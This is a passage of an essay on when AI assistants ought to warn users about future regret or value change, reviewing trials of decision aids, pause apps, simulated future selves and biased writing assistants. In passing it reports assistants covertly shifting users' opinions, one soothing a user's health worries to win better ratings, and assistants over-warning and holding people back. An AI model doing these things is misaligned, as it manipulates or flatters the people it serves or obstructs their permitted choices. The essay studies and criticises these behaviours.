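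> You told me in March that you want to leave the firm after three years and work for poor clients. Of 40 lawyers who joined similar firms with a similar plan, 28 were still there ten years later, and most of those 28 no longer wanted to leave. The real share who stay could be from about 55 to 85 per cent, and you may differ from them in ways I can't see. You have said you would hate to end up like that, but if your values change as theirs did, you will probably be glad of it.

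A regret predictor can't produce this second message. It is trained on people's later verdicts, and people who change as Clara and Bob do are mostly content afterwards, so it would rate both Clara's job and the conspiracy material that turns Bob into a believer as safe. The forecaster needs records of people's values from before and after the change. Telling Bob "you may regret this" would also be a mistake, because he won't, and once he is a believer he could cite his lack of regret as proof that the warning was wrong.

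### A rule for when to warn

Assistants can't warn people about everything, and some warnings do harm. One possible rule, offered here as an illustration and not as a tested method, is to warn if

p q L > (1 − p) r G + c

where

- *p* is the chance that the person will regret the choice,
- *q* is the chance that a warning prevents a choice they would regret,
- *L* is what they are saved when it does,
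- *r* is the chance that a warning prevents a choice they would have welcomed,
- *G* is what they lose when it does, and
- *c* is the cost of interrupting them.

The left side is the expected benefit of the warning and the right side is its expected harm. Suppose q = 0.2, L = 100, r = 0.05, G = 40 and c = 0.5. At p = 0.1, the benefit is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 and the harm is 0.9 × 0.05 × 40 + 0.5 = 2.3, so the assistant should keep quiet. At p = 0.2, the benefit is 4 and the harm is 2.1, so it should warn. The two sides are equal when p is about 0.11, but this threshold changes a lot if the other numbers change.

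| Assumption | Warn if the risk of regret is above |
|---|---|
| The numbers above | 11% |
| Interrupting costs four times as much (c = 2) | 18% |
| The warning puts off twice as many people who would have welcomed the choice (r = 0.1) | 19% |
| The warning is equally likely to put off both groups (q = r = 0.05) | 36% |

Under this rule, even an inaccurate predictor can be useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the predictor gave 70 correct alarms and 270 false ones. With the original numbers, warning all 1,000 people would do more harm than good, with a net result of 2,000 − 1,800 − 500 = −300. Warning only the 340 people the predictor flags gives 1,400 − 540 − 170 = +690.

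The cost *c* includes the few seconds a warning takes and its effect on how people treat later warnings. *Gradual Interventions* notes, in discussing phone apps, that people who find an interruption intrusive or paternalistic may start to resist it. They may then ignore a later warning that matters more. *L* is also easy to overestimate. If the woman would regret staying as much as going, a warning that keeps her at home doesn't reduce her regret.

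The rule works less well for a warning about value change. *L* is positive by Clara's values at 25, because preventing the change would avoid a loss, and negative by her values at 35, because preventing it would cause one. The calculation doesn't show which set of values to use. A better reason to warn her may be that at 25 she would want to know.

### Trials of regret prompts and decision aids

The values of *q* and *r* depend on how people respond to warnings, so estimating them requires trials. A warning may change how people feel, what they do, or whether they later regret what they did. Trials have mostly measured feelings and behaviour, partly because measuring later regret takes so long.

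The simplest method is to ask people how much they would regret a choice. O'Carroll, Shepherd and colleagues tested this in *Anticipated regret and organ donor registration* (2016), a trial with 14,509 members of the public. Among people who weren't yet registered as organ donors, 6.4 per cent of those who got only a short background questionnaire registered within six months, compared with 4.5 per cent of those who also answered questions about donation, including how much they would regret not registering. Earlier, smaller studies had found that such prompts encouraged people to act. The researchers suspect that some of the added questions reminded people of what they disliked about donation. If so, the question about regret may not have caused the lower rate, but the trial still shows that a well-meant prompt can have the opposite of its intended effect.

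Decision aids are the method with the best evidence for improving decisions. They are leaflets, videos or websites that set out a patient's options and the chances of each outcome, and they often help patients work out what matters most to them. A 2024 Cochrane review by Stacey and colleagues covered 209 trials and found that patients who used an aid knew more, judged the risks more accurately and more often chose an option that matched their stated values. In the 22 trials that measured later regret, however, their average regret score was only about one point lower out of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps there was little regret to prevent, or perhaps much of it came from bad outcomes that the aids could not have changed.

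An AI could also collect reports from people who made each choice, such as emigrants and people who stayed at home. In Gilbert's speed-dating experiment, one stranger's report helped women predict their own enjoyment, but they were predicting feelings only a few minutes ahead. The experiment doesn't show that hearing from both groups would reduce someone's regrets ten years later. The AI would also have to look for people who are hard to find, such as emigrants who came back after a year.

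### A pause before acting

Some tools give people time to reconsider, rather than information. When users try to open an app they have chosen to limit, the phone app One Sec shows a short message, makes them wait a few seconds, and then offers them the option of not opening it.

*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning and colleagues, 2023) followed 280 people who used One Sec for six weeks. Users backed out of 36 per cent of their attempts to open the apps, and their attempts fell by 37 per cent compared with the first week. Together, these effects reportedly meant that users opened the apps 57 per cent less often than they had tried to at the start. Users also said they were more satisfied with how they used the apps. But people may install One Sec when they are using their phones unusually heavily, so some of the fall in attempts might have happened anyway.

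The researchers then tested the parts of One Sec separately in an online experiment with 500 people, who could choose whether to watch social media clips. The option to back out reduced viewing most, and the delay also reduced it. The message encouraging people to think about what they were doing had no effect. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes warnings will help people, because the message is the part most like a warning.

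Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, analysed an average of 13 weeks of records from 1,039 existing users of One Sec, which makes people wait, for six seconds by default, before opening certain apps. Over time, users tried to open these apps less often but went ahead with a growing share of their attempts. Haliburton and colleagues take this as a sign that people were opening the apps more intentionally, but users may also have got used to the delay. Users also took breaks from One Sec, during which their app use seemed to rise. The study recruited people through a banner inside One Sec, so it would have missed anyone who had already deleted it.

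These studies measured behaviour and satisfaction, but not whether people had fewer sessions they regretted. One Sec also interrupts every attempt, including the ones users would have been glad of. Ahmed and colleagues criticise existing tools for responding to what people do on their phones rather than to the state they are in. A regret predictor could in principle limit the pause to sessions a person is likely to regret, though current predictors aren't accurate enough to do this for most people.

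A six-second pause can help with a decision that takes one second. It adds little for someone deciding whether to emigrate, who already has weeks to think, and someone whose values are drifting may never reach a point where a pause would help.

### Talking to a simulated future self

A more elaborate method lets people question a simulated older version of themselves. In *Future You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024) asked people aged 18 to 30 about their lives and what they hoped for at 60. A language model turned each user's answers into a life story, then chatted with them as their 60-year-old self, next to an artificially aged photograph of them. The chat lasted at least ten minutes. The researchers analysed results from 344 people in four groups, who rated themselves on seven-point scales before and after.

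| Group | People | Change in anxiety | Change in connection to future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about their life, then chat with future self | 73 | −0.68 | +0.42 |
| Questions about their life only | 76 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| Chat with an ordinary chatbot | 103 | −0.12 | +0.06 |
| Neither | 92 | +0.21 | 0.00 |

"Connection" here combines how similar people feel to their future self, how vividly they can imagine it and how much they like it. The group that only answered questions gained about half as much connection as the group that also chatted. The difference in anxiety between the two kinds of chat narrowly missed statistical significance. The groups didn't differ in how much their optimism changed, or in how much more they considered the future consequences of their actions. The researchers took all measurements right after a single session and recorded no later behaviour or regret.

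Lower anxiety may be good for the user, but it isn't obviously the right goal for a warning, because someone about to make a bad choice may need to worry more. The simulation was also poorly suited to warning people about value change, because it built the older self from the younger one's hopes and told the language model that the person had succeeded in their career. Participants noticed that their future self's values seemed much like their own. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that this may counter the end of history illusion by showing people that their core identity can last even if their lives change. But meeting an older self with the same values seems more likely to strengthen the illusion.

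*AI Has Shown Me My Future. Here's What I've Learned* (Mitchell, 2025) describes how the journalist Heidi Mitchell, at 50, used the system to talk to a simulation of herself at 80. The simulation predicted that she would write a book and have six grandchildren, but it left her values unchanged, predicting that her "passion for creating positive change" would never fade.

A later trial, *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), used decisions people were really facing. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 to name two options they were torn between, such as law school and medical school. Most then talked to one or more animated versions of themselves, thirty years older and speaking in a copy of their voice. Each version had taken a different option. In one group, a language model had invented a third option. The control group thought the decision over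 without help.

| Older selves that participants met | Outcome | Share | Share in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One who took the first option | Switched to the first option | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| One who took the second option | Switched to the second option | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| One for each option | Switched to either option | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| One for each option and one for an invented option | Chose an option outside the original two | 20.0% | 2.7% |

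The groups had about 38 people each, so the last row compares eight people with one. The first two differences could be due to chance. The conversations also didn't reduce people's sense of conflict about the decision any more than thinking alone did. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recorded what people preferred immediately afterwards, but not what they later did or how they felt about it.

The researchers designed every older self to describe a good outcome, so nobody met one who regretted their choice. A fifth of one group chose an option that a language model had just invented. They may have discovered something they really wanted, or they may have been swayed by seeing a happy older self with their own face. Asking them again in five years would help to show which.

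Older studies do show some effects on behaviour. According to Pataranutaporn and colleagues, bank customers who saw images of their future selves were 16 per cent more likely to pay into a retirement account. But most people who save too little already want to save more, so the images helped them act on a value they already held. That is easier than helping someone foresee values they don't yet have.

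### Warnings that people hear and don't use

A warning about value change would be most useful if people who knew about an influence could resist it. A study of AI writing assistants suggests that they often can't. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), 2,582 people wrote short essays in two experiments, some of them while a language model set to favour one side kept suggesting how to continue. The study extended *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 1,506 people that found a similar influence on opinions about social media.

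*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who saw suggestions in favour of the tests ended up almost half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. The suggestions also had more influence than a list of the same arguments read before writing. Even the people who accepted none of the suggestions, about 30 per cent, were closer to the assistant's view. This last result is weaker evidence, because people who chose to refuse every suggestion may have differed from the control group to begin with.

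The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers told some of them before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others straight afterwards. Both groups moved towards the assistant's view as much as people who weren't told. Ignorance of the bias therefore can't fully explain the influence, although most people in the experiments were unaware of the influence. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people the assistant helped called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

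The experiments measured opinions on policies shortly after people had written about them, so they don't show that anyone's lasting values changed. The warnings were general, like the notice under a chatbot that it can make mistakes. Pointing out the slant in each suggestion as it appeared might work better, as Williams-Ceci has suggested. People who had agreed to write the essay saw the suggestions whether or not they had been warned, but Bob could respond to a warning by never opening the conspiracy site, so he wouldn't have to resist its material.

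People don't always avoid an influence they know about and dislike. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without AI help. Readers thought the writers were more opinionated when AI had helped them. The writers objected to many such distortions, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. When the researchers trained a system to distort less, users accepted less of its text.

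### How a warning can change what it predicts

A forecast of regret can affect whether someone regrets a choice. If the woman moves abroad after reading that people like her are often unhappy there, she may put off making friends and treat every bad week as confirmation of the forecast. A warning could also lead her to keep in closer touch with her parents, and so prevent the regret without changing her decision.

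These effects make warnings hard to evaluate. Suppose that 100 people would accept a job abroad and 10 of them would regret it. With the earlier values of *q* and *r*, a warning keeps 2 of the 10 and 4.5 of the other 90 at home. Of the 93.5 who still go, 8 regret it, so the regret rate among those who go falls only from 10 to 8.6 per cent, even though the warning worked exactly as the rule assumed. If the warning instead stopped 9 of the 10, the rate would fall to about 1 per cent. If developers then retrained their predictor on the people who went, it would rate similar people as low-risk and stop warning them. Developers could avoid this by withholding the warning from a small random group, but they would have to justify leaving those people without it.

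Warnings can also steer people towards the warner's values, because whoever decides which changes deserve a warning has some power over which ones happen. An assistant could warn Ruth that reading about farms may change what she is willing to eat, but not warn Clara that the law firm may change her values. Even if the warning to Ruth were accurate, warning only her would favour Clara's change over hers.

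Even an assistant that warned people about every change they now reject would be biased towards their present values. Before the man who lost a prejudice because of the person at the next desk started the job, an assistant could correctly have warned him that he was likely to lose it, and that by his values at the time this would betray his friends. If he had turned down the job because of the warning, he would have kept the prejudice. An assistant that warned too readily could hold people back, as Tomašev and colleagues' simulated assistants did.

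### Consent, neutral wording and stated values

An assistant could deal with part of this by asking people in advance which kinds of change they want to be warned about and how often. The man with the prejudice might not want such warnings, and Clara might ask for a yearly reminder of her plan. People who want more than a reminder can bind themselves in advance, with the difficulties that self-binding brings. However, what people consent to also depends on their values at the time. Once Bob believed the conspiracy theory, he would probably ask the assistant to turn his warnings off, and it would have to decide whether to honor that request.

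Neutral wording means giving the figures for both options in the same form and including people who were glad as well as those who weren't. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, argues that AI tools should help people before they reach a conclusion by setting out evidence and trade-offs, instead of recommending an option and then defending it. Koon doesn't report a trial of this proposal, but it fits the problem well because a list of trade-offs can let users apply their own values, while a recommendation has to adopt somebody's. No wording is completely neutral. "Ten of 50 regretted it" and "40 of 50 did not" describe the same people, but users may feel differently depending on which they read. An assistant can give both figures, but it still has to choose which facts to mention.

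The assistant can also appeal to what the user has said they value. The message to Clara did this by quoting her plan and noting when she had described it. This makes the developer's values less likely to influence the warning, and Clara can check the quotation or say that she has changed her mind. A trial of the phone app Wellspent offers mildly encouraging evidence. The app shows users a full-screen message when they reach a time limit they set themselves. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports that Wellspent reduced the time people spent on their most problematic apps but didn't increase their confidence in their self-control. The trial didn't compare users' own limits with limits set by someone else, so it can't show that the appeal to their own standards made the difference.

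People's stated values can be out of date, and the assistant may have helped form them. Quoting those values in a warning doesn't settle whether a change would be good, just as the "as judged by themselves" test doesn't settle whether a nudge is good. A warning can also change what it predicts, even if the assistant asks for consent and words its message carefully.

### What developers' rules ask of assistants

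Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their assistants should behave. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, some people who ask for help with code don't want to learn programming, but others do, and Claude should treat them differently. The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, that is a sign that something has gone wrong. Claude should lean towards respecting people's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only them.

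Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant may object politely when a request conflicts with the user's long-term goals, but should respect the user's final decision. It must not steer users towards an agenda of its own. An October 2025 revision added that the assistant should support people's ties to others and not encourage them to withdraw and rely on it emotionally.

Both documents seem to allow the warning about the job abroad, and both give reasons to object to the assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her health because calm users gave better ratings. They are harder to apply to Clara, whose long-term goals at 25 conflict with those at 35. She might endorse her reliance on an assistant at one age and not at the other. If at 35 she asks the assistant to help her become a partner in the firm, which is now her long-term goal, it should probably help under either document. If she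 had let it keep a record of the plan she described at 25, it could also offer to show her that record.
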